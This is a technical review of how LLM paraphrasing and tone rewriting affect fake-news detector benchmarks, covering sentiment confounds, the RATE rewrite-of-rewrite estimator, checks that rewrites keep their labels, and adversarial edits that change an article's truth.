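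Some researchers call passing a fake story through a language model to hide its origins "LLM laundering". In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) had GPT, Llama and Pegasus paraphrase both real and fake items. They tested 17 detectors on about 10,500 COVID-19 items. All 17 did worse on all three sets of paraphrases, with F1 falling by 1 to 5 points for GPT, 1 to 6 for Llama and 3 to 7 for Pegasus. These drops are modest compared with those in the style and sentiment experiments, but the datasets and rewriters differ, so it isn't valid to subtract one from the other.

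Pegasus also produced the paraphrases that were least similar in meaning to the originals, so the larger drops in detector scores it caused may come partly from lost content. Results were mixed on LIAR, the collection of short political claims, and paraphrasing often raised the scores. On LIAR, the detectors had to choose among six degrees of truth, and their F1 scores of only about 0.2 were too low to reveal much about robustness.

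Das and Dodge suggest that shifts in sentiment cause some of the failures. They used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, on a fake COVID-19 item that BERT had caught. The words that counted towards "fake" included "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama's paraphrase used more positive language, such as "essential tip", and BERT called it real. To see how common such shifts were, Das and Dodge calculated

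S = (P_h − N_h) − (P_l − N_l),

where P and N are positive and negative sentiment scores between 0 and 1, h stands for the human text and l for the language model's version. A positive S means that the paraphrase is more negative than the original. Among GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items, S was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 6.9% of cases.

This makes sentiment a plausible cause but doesn't establish it. The explanation is based on a few inspected examples, and Das and Dodge did not report whether the detectors failed more often on the items whose sentiment had shifted. *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, the conference version of the study, also describes the shift only as "possible".

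The shifts in tone matter for test design whether or not they affect these detectors. Many of the affected paraphrases still scored high on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, so a designer who asks for a plain paraphrase and checks it with BERTScore may still get a text with a different tone.

Wan and colleagues also planted the traces of generic rewriting as a shortcut, as they had done with sentiment and formality. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78% to 17%. DeBERTa's fell from 80% to 11%, below its 19% when sentiment was the shortcut. A detector can thus learn the traces of machine rewriting about as readily as tone.

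Their results for untrained models come closer to a paraphrase control, since those models could not learn the planted link. Llama 3's average accuracy was 58.8% on the original texts, 54.8% after generic rewriting and 52.6% after rewriting for sentiment. Generic rewriting, which did not ask for a change of sentiment, therefore caused a drop about two thirds as large as rewriting for sentiment did. Accuracy was 56.4% after rewriting for formality and 56.9% after rewriting for word difficulty, both higher than after generic rewriting. But one of the three generic prompts asked for a "serious, calm and informative" style, so this condition also includes a change of tone.

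### How much depends on the rewriter

Mehdiyev (2026), in *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, compared three newer rewriters on the same articles from ISOT, a collection of political news from 2016 and 2017 whose fake articles come from highly partisan publishers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrote 1,000 fake articles once, instructed to use "a different style" and keep the factual claim. Mehdiyev kept the 906 articles whose claim survived in all three versions, according to a panel of language models. The table gives each detector's F1 for the fake class. The first two detectors are simple classifiers based on word frequencies.

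| Detector | Original fakes | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.7 | 85.7 | 91.6 | 85.6 |
| Support vector machine | 99.6 | 93.6 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 98.7 | 90.8 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 98.5 | 89.4 | 73.8 | 86.3 |

A designer who used only Claude would conclude that DeBERTa is by far the weakest of the four detectors, but with only Gemini it would appear slightly better than RoBERTa and the logistic regression. DeBERTa's score of 73.8 means it caught only about 59% of Claude's versions, since its errors on the real articles did not change. Mehdiyev slightly overstates the result in concluding that each detector has its own worst rewriter, because Gemini was the worst for two detectors, and for one of them it was only 0.1 points worse than GPT-4o. Each score also comes from a single training run and a single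 rewriting, so DeBERTa's low score on Claude's versions needs to be replicated.

The amount of rewriting did not predict how much the detectors' performance fell. Mehdiyev measured 20 text features and found that Claude's versions differed most from the originals and Gemini's least, yet Gemini's versions hurt the performance of three of the four detectors more than Claude's did. Mehdiyev attributes this to the features each detector relies on, but did not test the explanation by changing one feature at a time.

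All three rewriters also shortened sentences by 26% to 32%, used 22% to 29% fewer pronouns and removed about half of the exclamation marks. Claude made the average article slightly more negative, while Gemini moved it close to neutral. Machine rewriting made fake articles look real here, but it made real articles look fake in Su and colleagues' experiment. The direction of provenance's effect depends on which features went with each label in the detector's training data. In ISOT, a loud partisan tone went with the "fake" label, and the rewriters toned the articles down.

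Mehdiyev rewrote only the fake articles and left the real ones unchanged. This is a sensible way to imitate a forger who uses a language model, but it means that the fake articles in the test are exactly the machine-rewritten ones. A detector that had learned to recognise machine-written text would score very well even if it could not tell true articles from false ones.

### Controls that hold provenance fixed

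A designer can reduce the confound by choosing a better comparison. The gloomy item about the Millhaven pool illustrates the options.

| Comparison | What differs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human original and cheerful rewrite | Tone, provenance and other side effects | Doesn't separate them |
| Human original and plain paraphrase | Provenance and other side effects | Paraphrasing can also shift the tone |
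| Gloomy rewrite and cheerful rewrite | Tone, and side effects that occur in only one direction | The "gloomy" prompt may deepen the gloom |

The plain paraphrase should use the same model and prompt as the tone rewrite, with only the request about tone removed. Suppose a detector scores 85 on the originals, 79 on the paraphrases and 70 on the set with reversed tone. Paraphrasing without a request to change the tone lowers the score by six points, and the further drop of nine points is an estimate of the effect of changing the tone. This estimate will be too low if the tone of the paraphrases also shifts in the same direction, as it did in some of GPT's paraphrases of the COVID-19 items. Measuring the paraphrases' tone as well as their similarity to the originals would show whether this has happened.

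In the last comparison, the rewriter gives an article the attribute value it already has, so both versions are machine-written from prompts that name a tone. Asking for a gloomy version may make a gloomy article gloomier, and the designer therefore needs to measure the article's tone before and after rewriting.

Tahmasebi and colleagues measured their reported drops against the human-written originals. Their counts also let us score nine pairings of tones, all of them machine-written, so machine authorship cannot explain the gap between the best and worst pairings, which is 26 points on PolitiFact and 37 on GossipCop. This gap is stronger evidence that sentiment affects LLaMA-3.1-8B than any comparison with the originals, although some side effects of rewriting may still differ between tones.

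Wu and colleagues' four style sets allow the same kind of comparison because GPT-3.5 rewrote all of them. The large gaps between the *National Enquirer* and *Sun* sets therefore show that the choice of publisher matters, regardless of any general effect of machine rewriting.

AdSent, Tahmasebi and colleagues' own detector, includes this control. It neutralises articles before both training and classification, so it never compares human-written text with machine-written text. That may account for some of its robustness, separately from the neutral tone.

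If the drop is similar with several rewriters, it probably doesn't come from one model's quirks. Park and colleagues found similar drops with GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. But averaging over rewriters can't remove habits they share, such as the shorter sentences and missing exclamation marks in Mehdiyev's data.

Designers also need to know how often predictions change when the text stays the same. In Lai's rerun, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed many of its answers even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Running both the original and the rewrite more than once in the same session makes it easier to tell an effect of rewriting from this variation.

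### Neutralising an article twice

Tahmasebi and colleagues ran one check on the rewriting. They had the rewriter neutralise the positive, negative and neutral versions of the PolitiFact test articles. LLaMA-3.1-8B's macro-F1 on each of the three new sets was within 2 points of its 59.3 on the articles neutralised once. The share of articles whose label changed from right to wrong also stayed within 2.33 percentage points, or about two articles if the share refers to all 90.

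In the check, articles made cheerful and then neutral gave about the same result as articles made neutral directly, so the outcome doesn't depend much on the tone before the last step. This also suggests that a second rewriting does little further damage, at least for this rewriter, this detector and these 90 articles.

Tahmasebi and colleagues go further and conclude that neutralisation directly affects detection. This doesn't follow from the check, because all the versions it compares are machine-written. The 13-point drop occurred earlier, between the human originals and the first neutral versions. If machine writing had caused the entire drop, a second rewriting would still produce machine-written text, and the score would stay near 59. The score would also stay near 59 if sentiment had caused the entire drop, so the check can't distinguish between the two explanations.

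The first round of rewriting is more informative because it allows a comparison among machine-rewritten versions. The model scored lower on the neutral versions than on the positive and negative ones, so neutral tone does seem to make the task harder for it. But we can't tell from these gaps how much of the 13-point drop is due to tone, because the originals weren't uniformly positive or uniformly negative.

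### RATE: comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite

A second rewriting is more useful if the designer makes it part of the comparison. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, which give chatbot responses numerical scores that developers use to train language models. Its *Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator* is meant to measure how much an attribute of a response, such as its length or sentiment, changes the score.

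Let W be an attribute with two values, 0 and 1. Write R(y) for the score of a text y, leaving out the user's prompt for simplicity. The target is the average treatment effect,

ATE = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same text that differ only in W. Comparing the average scores of existing texts with W = 1 and W = 0 is unreliable, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Comparing each text with one rewrite of it is better, but any side effect of rewriting appears on only one side of the comparison.

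RATE puts the side effect on both sides. Let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y with the attribute set to w. The estimated effect for each text is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has W = 1,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original has W = 0.

For a positive review, this means making it negative, then making the result positive again, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. The original's score is not used. Averaging the differences separately over the texts that started with W = 1 and over the others gives the effect for each group. The ATE estimate is the average of these two effects, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

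Reber and colleagues prove that, under two main assumptions, the estimate is right on average and becomes more precise with more texts. They divide a text's features into the attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes (such as topic) and features ξ that it may change (such as grammar).

1. *The side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.* Whether the rewriter changes W from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, the new ξ comes from the same probability distribution.
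2. *The side effects add to the score separately.* The score can be written as R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so a change in ξ has the same effect whatever the values of W and Z.

The proof starts from the average difference between the two rewritten versions, which is R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z), plus the average of R₂ for one rewrite, minus the average of R₂ for the other. The first assumption makes the two R₂ averages equal, so they cancel. The second ensures that the remaining difference is also the effect of W in the original text, even though ξ was different there. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are sufficient for the method to work and don't claim that they always hold.

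The main RATE experiment used an attribute that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. The researchers added typing errors only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews to change the first letter and corrected the errors without being asked. One review scored −7.6 with its errors, −5.6 after the first rewrite and −5.6 after the second. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the initial vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole collection, the estimates from single rewrites and from unedited reviews both moved further from zero as the share of misspelled words increased, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

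A second experiment is closer to misinformation detection because it used a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model. A review's length should have little effect on whether the classifier labels it positive. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero. The single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew stronger, but it was also small, so the second rewrite made less difference here than in the test with typing errors.

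### A worked example for a detector

Reber and colleagues did not test misinformation detectors, so applying RATE to them extends the method. The detector's probability that an article is fake can replace the reward. In the following invented example, a gloomy tone (W = 1) adds 0.20 to this probability compared with a cheerful tone (W = 0), and machine rewriting adds 0.10.

| | Pool item (gloomy original) | Library item (cheerful original) |
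|---|---|---|
| Human original | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| First rewrite | 0.60 (cheerful) | 0.45 (gloomy) |
| Second rewrite | 0.80 (gloomy) | 0.25 (cheerful) |
| Effect of gloom from one rewrite | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Effect of gloom from RATE | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 | 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 |

With one rewrite, machine writing halves the measured effect for the pool item and inflates it for the library item. The two errors would cancel in a collection with equal numbers of gloomy and cheerful articles. But if 80 of 100 articles were gloomy, the single-rewrite average would be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14, while RATE's would still be 0.20.

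If the detector answers "fake" above 0.50, its label is the same for all of these versions, so an accuracy score would not show the effect. RATE measures how far the probability moves, which complements the drop but can't replace it.

### Where the assumptions could fail

The first assumption is doubtful when rewriting in one direction is harder than in the other. Making a wedding report gloomy requires inventing more than making it cheerful does, and Tahmasebi and colleagues found that most factual errors in negative rewrites came from altered quotations. If such errors added another 0.05 to the probability of "fake" whenever the rewriter made the pool item gloomy, RATE's estimate would be 0.25 instead of 0.20. Some articles may also have no clear tone to change. When GPT-4o had to add negative sentiment to a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote "annoyingly the same size".

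Side effects can also build up. The typing-error experiment suits RATE well because once GPT-4o has corrected the spelling, a second rewrite has nothing left to correct. But the hard-news rewrites in Lai's experiment were much shorter than the originals, and a second rewrite might shorten them again, in which case RATE would compare a short text with a shorter one. Tahmasebi and colleagues' second neutralisation is reassuring on this point, but only for their prompt, which forbade the rewriter to summarise.

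A rewriter may also refuse the most extreme articles. Mehdiyev obtained usable versions of only 929 of the 1,000 fake articles from Gemini and attributes the missing 71 to refusals of strongly partisan text. An estimate based on the remaining articles may not hold for the missing ones.

The second assumption is harder for a detector to meet because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a gloomy tone and machine writing each add 2 to the detector's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and a cheerful human-written article has log-odds of 0.

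| Version | Log-odds | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, human-written | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gloomy, human-written | 2 | 0.88 |
| Cheerful, machine-written | 2 | 0.88 |
| Gloomy, machine-written | 4 | 0.98 |

In human-written text, gloom raises the probability by 0.38. Comparing a gloomy original with one rewrite gives 0.88 − 0.88 = 0, as if tone had no effect. RATE gives 0.98 − 0.88 = 0.10, which is better but still far too low. Applied to the log-odds, RATE gives the correct effect, 4 − 2 = 2. Log-odds are therefore the better choice for a detector if it supplies a usable probability and not just a one-word answer.

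Log-odds don't help if the detector reacts to tone differently in human-written and machine-written text. In the extreme case, a detector might give every machine-written article the same high probability of being fake. Su and colleagues' RoBERTa came close, labelling nearly all the machine-written fakes and three quarters of the paraphrased real articles "fake". RATE would find no effect of tone in the extreme case, even if tone decided every prediction about human-written news. Comparing human-written articles of different tones could reveal that effect, but the articles might differ in other ways too.

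To find out whether a detector relies on tone, a designer has to hold provenance (human or machine) fixed. But a forger who uses a language model changes tone and provenance together, so a designer who wants to predict whether the forged article will get past the detector needs the total change in the detector's output from the human original to the rewrite.

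## Checking that the rewritten articles keep their labels

Comparing two machine-written versions of an article controls for machine authorship, but a rewrite may still change a fact, which can make the inherited label wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume each emotional rewrite has the same label as its original. They inspected some rewrites by hand and report that the main claims were "generally preserved", but they give no number. Singh and colleagues, who reused sets A to D, also describe the rewrites as changing style but not facts.

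### One expert and 30 articles

Tahmasebi and colleagues had a misinformation expert compare 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten for each sentiment. The expert marked a pair as changed if any fact differed. None of the ten neutral rewrites were marked as changed, but three of the ten negative ones were, mostly because forcing a negative tone had altered quotations. Lai reviewed ten of the celebrity stories rewritten as hard news and found that nine kept the key facts. In *MANTIS*, two annotators accepted 58 of 60 rewrites.

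The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, which works for small samples. Each interval is a range of true preservation rates that fit the result reasonably well.

| Rewrites | Facts kept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentiment | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Negative sentiment | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Hard-news style | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| *MANTIS* | 58 of 60 | 89% to 99% |

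Ten articles are enough to show that most neutral rewrites keep their facts, but not that nearly all do. If a quarter of all neutral rewrites changed a fact, a random sample of ten would still include no such rewrites about 6% of the time. The sample also can't establish that neutral rewriting is safer than negative rewriting. If three failures fell at random among 20 rewrites, all three would land in the same group of ten about 21% of the time. Tahmasebi and colleagues write that this check "guaranteed" the preservation of facts in their reversed set, a far stronger claim than the check can support. The check also included no GossipCop articles.

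An article can contain an altered quotation and still deserve its label, so the expert's question did not quite test whether the labels were correct. The share of negative rewrites with a correct label may be higher than 70%.

### Models as judges

Tahmasebi and colleagues also asked LLaMA-3.1-8B whether the two versions of each article presented the same facts. They compared its answers with the expert's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

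κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the judges agree. p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave "changed" and "unchanged" as often as before, but at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The reported value was 0.66. These invented counts for 30 pairs give nearly the same result:

| | Expert: changed | Expert: unchanged |
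|---|---|---|
| Model: changed | 4 | 2 |
| Model: unchanged | 1 | 23 |

The judges agree on 27 of 30 pairs, so p_o is 0.90. Chance agreement is (5/30 × 6/30) + (25/30 × 24/30) = 0.70, and kappa is 0.20/0.30 = 0.67. If the model had missed one more changed article, kappa would have been 0.52, so a value based on 30 pairs is very imprecise. LLaMA-3.1-8B was also one of the detectors under test, and a model whose verdicts shift with tone may be a poor judge of whether only the tone has changed.

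Wu and colleagues checked for entailment instead. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. They had GPT-3.5 summarise the central claim of one version of an article, then answer yes or no to whether the other version entailed that claim.

| Dataset | Original entails the rewrite's claim | Rewrite entails the original's claim |
|---|---|---|
| GossipCop | 86.20% | 89.17% |
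| LUN | 89.22% | 87.53% |

The first column is a test for additions and the second for losses. An article can pass one test and fail the other, so the share of GossipCop articles that passed both could be anywhere from 75% to 86%.

These figures cover only "objective" rewrites, so they provide little evidence about real articles rewritten in the style of the *National Enquirer*, which encourages more embellishment. GPT-3.5 wrote the new versions, summarised the claims and judged the entailment, so some of the failures may be its own errors of judgement. Testing whether each article entailed the claim summarised from it would have shown how many.

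### How often people find that the meaning has changed

Researchers had doubts about such tests before language models could rewrite a whole article. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's output changes. In one case, TextFooler changed the description of a film from "riveting" to "baffling". Human judges rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the team's minimum of 4 ("agree").

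Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until judges agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning. On three collections of reviews, TextFooler's success rate fell from between 85% and 93% to between 5% and 14%. Stricter rules also exclude some harmless substitutions, so some of the lost successes were valid. Still, much of the classifiers' apparent weakness depended on loose rules for what counted as the same text.

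Current language models write far more fluently, but they still change meanings. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SheepDog, had gpt-oss-120b rewrite claims from scientific papers. For whole-sentence rewrites, they instructed the model not to change the facts. Four of the researchers gave 391 judgments on 282 of the claims.

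| Change requested | Judged to have kept the meaning |
|---|---|
| Make the claim more convincing to reviewers | 74.5% |
| Make the tone more cautious | 78.1% |
| Insert one hedging word | 84.5% |
| Insert one decorative word | 90.0% |

The figures for cautious and hedged claims are probably too favourable, because a filter had already removed the 26% of cautious versions that had a hedge just before a number or comparison, such as "roughly 30%".

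The annotators often disagreed about which claims had changed. On the 109 claims that two people judged, they gave the same answer 78.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25 because 83% of the answers were "preserved", which puts chance agreement at 0.83² + 0.17² = 0.72. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.28 and is 0.71 for the same answers. AC1 is high because the annotators agreed on the many easy cases, but the low kappa is a reason for caution about the few possibly changed claims, which matter most here.

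Individual annotators found a change in anywhere from 4.7% to 32.7% of the claims they judged. The result of a study with a single annotator, like Tahmasebi and colleagues', may therefore depend heavily on that person's standards.

The wording of the question put to annotators matters too. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of programs that detect machine-written text, reports that at least 92% of rewrites were fluent and "topically faithful", based on 300 pairs and three annotators. But a rewrite can stay on topic and still reverse the claim, as when a report that the Millhaven pool will stay open becomes one that it will shut. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when a single word has reversed the meaning.

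### Why real articles lose their labels more easily

If an article is labeled real because its claims are true, changing one detail can make it false. For example, if the Millhaven library reopened on Monday, a version that says Tuesday is wrong. A fake article usually stays false after such a change. If a story says the council will shut the pool on Thursday, but the council has no plans to shut it, changing the day to Friday leaves the story false.

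A fake article needs a more specific kind of change to become true, but rewriters do make such changes. They may drop, weaken or correct the false claim. For example, "Some residents fear that the pool will shut" could be true even though the original claim was false. Wu and colleagues print a rewrite of an article about Malia Obama in which the headline's claim that police "busted" her becomes only a claim that her activities "raise concerns". If the original was labelled "fake" because of its headline, the rewrite removed much of the reason for that label.

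*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on 400 false claims from FEVER, a collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrote each claim using five methods meant to mislead a verifier, a classifier that compares a claim with the evidence. One claim dated a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral's version gave the correct year and the verifier stopped rejecting it, which the usual count treats as a successful attack.

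Such cases were common. When Mistral weakened or left out details, 294 of its 375 rewrites got past a verifier based on Gemma-7B, but only one of the 294 still made the original false claim. The usual automatic safeguard, a test of overall similarity to the original, would not have caught this. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, 154 claims got past the same verifier, and 151 of them also passed the similarity test. Only eight preserved the false claim.

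These rates are too high to apply directly to news rewriting, because some of the methods alter facts by design and the rewriters could see the correct evidence. The method closest to a change of style reworded claims in conversational language. GPT-4.1's rewrites using this method appeared to mislead the Gemma verifier 64 times, but only nine of those rewrites kept the false claim. They appeared to mislead a BERT verifier 42 times, and 34 of those rewrites kept it. The Gemma verifier had been more accurate on the original claims, and most of its apparent failures came from rewrites that had changed the claim.

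### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a test set has 100 real and 100 fake articles, and rewriting makes 30 of the real ones false. A perfect judge of truth answers "real" for the 70 that are still true and "fake" for the other 130. Thirty of those correct answers count as errors because the articles are still labeled "real". F1 is 82.4% for the real class and 87.0% for the fake class, so macro-F1 is 84.7%, and the perfect judge appears to lose 15 points because of rewriting.

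| Real articles made false | Fake articles made true | Macro-F1 of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 10% | 0% | 95.0 |
| 30% | 0% | 84.7 |
| 30% | 10% | 79.8 |

The 30% is a pessimistic estimate because it counts every changed fact in the expert's check of negative rewrites as a changed label. The check was also small, so the perfect judge's score could be anywhere from about 67 to 95 across the confidence interval for seven out of ten.

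The reversed sentiment set is especially prone to this problem because it rewrites the real articles in a negative tone. Negative rewrites had the most factual errors, and an error is more likely to make the label wrong on a real article than on a fake one. After negative rewriting, LLaMA-3.1-8B changed its answer from "real" to "fake" on 13 of the 45 real PolitiFact articles. Thirty percent of 45 is 13.5, so changed facts could in principle account for all 13 of those changed answers.

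Incorrect labels probably don't explain by themselves why a detector that depends on tone changed its predictions. A model that reads only the article has little way of recognising that a quotation is wrong, and LLaMA made almost as many of these changes after positive rewriting. Incorrect labels are a greater problem for detectors that search for evidence, which can detect an altered fact and be marked wrong for it, so the same test set becomes less fair as detectors improve.

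### When no single claim decides the label

The calculation assumes that a label records whether an article is true. LUN's labels record only who published the original, which rewriting cannot change. Every label therefore stays literally correct, even if the rewriter reverses all the facts. If the label is meant to indicate truth, a checker has nothing to compare the rewrite with, because LUN does not record whether each original article was true.

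LUN's three kinds of fake article raise different problems.

- A satirical story in CNN's style may keep every invented event but lose the signals that it is a joke. It has turned from satire into a hoax. "Fake" is still a reasonable label, though the reason for it has changed.
- A hoax usually makes a false claim, so checking whether that claim is still there works well.
- Propaganda can mislead through slant while getting its facts right. If the rewriter removes the slant, the result may be a fair and accurate report with the label "fake".

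Morris and colleagues give a simple example of how a rewrite can keep a text's meaning but change its correct label. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" does this. Wu and colleagues' entailment figures for LUN are limited for the same reason, since they measure whether a rewrite keeps the central claim, not whether it keeps the joke or the slant.

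GossipCop stories are labelled fake if they score below 5 out of 10. Slightly more cautious wording may be enough to raise a story from 4 to 5 and change its label, while a story that scored 0 would have to describe different events. The real articles have no ratings, so a checker can only compare the rewrite with the original and assume that E! Online's story was accurate.

### A practical protocol

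The following procedure would address most of these weaknesses.

1. **Define what the label means before rewriting.** For a fact-checked article, write down the claim that the fact-checkers rejected or confirmed. Leave out satire and propaganda if their style is part of the reason for the label, or report them separately.

2. **Ask a different question about each class.** For a real article, ask whether the rewrite says anything that the original doesn't support. For a fake one, ask whether the rewrite still makes the false claim as firmly as before. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they had GPT-4o discard friendly tweets that no longer conveyed a conspiracy theory.

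3. **Give annotators a rule for borderline cases.** Wu, Ho and colleagues asked theirs to imagine evidence that would support one version but not the other. If such evidence could exist, the meaning had changed. Under this rule, "20%" and "approximately 20%" are different claims, but adding "fantastic" changes nothing. Their guidelines also treat "arguably" as a harmless change of tone. A news study should be stricter about words such as "allegedly", which can turn an accusation into a report of one.

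4. **Use at least two annotators for every pair.** Hide the requested tone and the detector's answers from them. Publish their raw agreement, kappa, AC1 and the share of pairs that each person marked as changed, then settle the disagreements by discussion.

5. **Check enough articles in each class and tone.** The PolitiFact test set has only 90 articles, so annotators can check them all. For a larger dataset, 200 random pairs in each group would give an interval of about 85% to 93% if 180 passed.

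6. **Test a model judge before relying on it.** It should be a different model from the rewriter and the detectors, and it should compare claims one at a time. In Cen and colleagues' audit of 400 pairs, two experts agreed well on which rewrites were valid, with a kappa of 0.84. A model that judged whole claims accepted half of the rewrites that the experts had rejected. The full system, which first split each claim into parts, accepted 18% of them. Overall agreement can hide such errors, so the share of changed articles that the judge misses needs its own figure.

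7. **Calculate the drop with and without the failures.** Remove a failed article from both the original and the altered set, so that the two still contain the same stories. Publish the result for the complete set as well. The articles that fail may be the ones whose tone was hardest to change, and removing them could make the test easier.

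## Experiments that change the truth of an article and keep its style

A detector that ignores what articles claim can get a perfect result on a test of tone, even if every rewritten article keeps its facts. Suppose a detector has learned that stories about swimming pools are usually fake and stories about libraries are usually real. It labels both Millhaven items correctly in any tone, so its accuracy does not drop. Only an edit that changes whether the article is true, such as replacing "reopened" with "stayed shut", would expose the flaw.

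Better training may not fix a failure on such an edit, because the text alone often doesn't reveal which version is true. But the failure does show that the detector's benchmark score came from something other than checking facts.

### Distorted facts, swapped roles and confounded causes

*Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of this kind, by a different team from the one that studied biases in FakeNewsNet. The researchers tested Fakebox, a detector that scores an article's text from 0 to 1. It labels text that scores above 0.6 "impartial", meaning that it reads like real news, and text that scores below 0.4 "biased". The researchers took real articles that Fakebox had labelled impartial and edited them by hand.

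| Edit | Example of the edit | Reported effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Distort a fact | 12 people injured becomes 24 people killed | Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered it by 0.0073 |
| Exchange subject and object | Police shoot a gangster becomes gangster shoots a policeman | None |
| Confound causes | One event becomes the cause of an unrelated one | Mixing articles that scored 0.7151 and 0.7652 produced one that scored 0.8585 |

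Zhou and colleagues explain that exchanging subject and object had no effect because the article still contains each word the same number of times. The mixed article is weaker evidence because, although it is incoherent, joining two true articles doesn't produce a false one unless someone adds a claim that one event caused the other.

The study describes individual cases and gives no success rate for any of the edits. Fakebox also performed poorly on unedited articles. It classified about 53% of 6,335 correctly, was unsure of about 15%, and called more of the real articles biased than impartial.

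Other models have also been insensitive to who did what to whom. In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) tested seven models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. They swapped the subject and object in 971 sentences and tested whether the new sentence followed from the original. In a sample of 100, people judged that it did in 2% of cases. The models predicted that it did in 85% to 99.7% of cases, although they were 85% to 88% accurate on the ordinary test. Training one model on such swaps raised its accuracy on them from 2% to 99%, but its accuracy on another edit, which moved an adjective from one noun to another, rose only from 5% to 6.5%. A detector that handles one kind of truth-changing edit may therefore fail on another.

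### Negations, party reversals and adverbs

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, used two edits that change whether a text is true and one that should not change the label. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on LIAR, merging its six degrees of truth into "real" and "fake", and another on the Kaggle Fake-News dataset of articles from the 2016 US election. The LIAR model was 57.5% accurate and the Kaggle model 98.8%.

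- *Negation.* A script changed "is" to "is not", "should" to "should not" and so on, or the reverse. An ideal detector would then give the opposite label.
- *Party reversal.* The researchers replaced Democratic politicians with random Republicans and vice versa. In one example, Elizabeth Warren takes Donald Trump's place in threatening to cancel Berkeley's federal funds. They used only real statements that the exchange would make untrue, so the right answer was always "fake".
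- *Adverb removal.* They deleted intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "completely" from fake statements, which should have remained "fake".

The last two columns give the average change in the probability of "fake".

| Edit | Should the label change? | Labels changed, LIAR | Labels changed, Kaggle | Probability, LIAR | Probability, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Yes | 15.5% | 0.3% | +0.021 | −0.0001 |
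| Party reversal | Yes | 20.0% | 4.0% | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Adverb removal | No | 0.0% | 0.9% | +0.027 | −0.008 |

The Kaggle model was almost perfect on ordinary articles, yet its prediction stayed the same after 99.7% of the negations. The LIAR model's predictions changed more often. Flores and Hao suggest that this is because LIAR's statements are more factual and less polarised. But the LIAR model was only 57.5% accurate on two labels, which is not far from guessing, so some of these changes may be due to instability.

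The average probabilities for negation are hard to interpret because a perfect detector's probability of "fake" would rise for negated real statements and fall for negated fake ones, and in a balanced set the two changes would cancel. The averages for party reversal are easier to interpret because all of those statements were real before the edit. The probability of "fake" should have risen sharply, but the Kaggle model's rose by only 0.014.

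A perfect detector might not have changed every label after negation either. Flores and Hao acknowledge that the script doesn't always negate a sentence completely, and a fake article with several false claims is still fake after one of them becomes true. These flaws could explain a score of 80%, but they probably don't explain one as low as 0.3%.

Both models seem robust to adverb removal. But Flores and Hao point out that this was the only edit that should not change the label, and that the models may be "simply unresponsive" to all three edits. One can't tell from the label counts whether a detector correctly ignores "absolutely" or ignores nearly everything. All the statements in this test were fake, so a detector that always answered "fake" would also have passed.

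In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to the Kaggle model's output and found that "totally" and "completely" contributed little. So this model probably doesn't use intensifiers as a shortcut, but this doesn't show that it uses facts.

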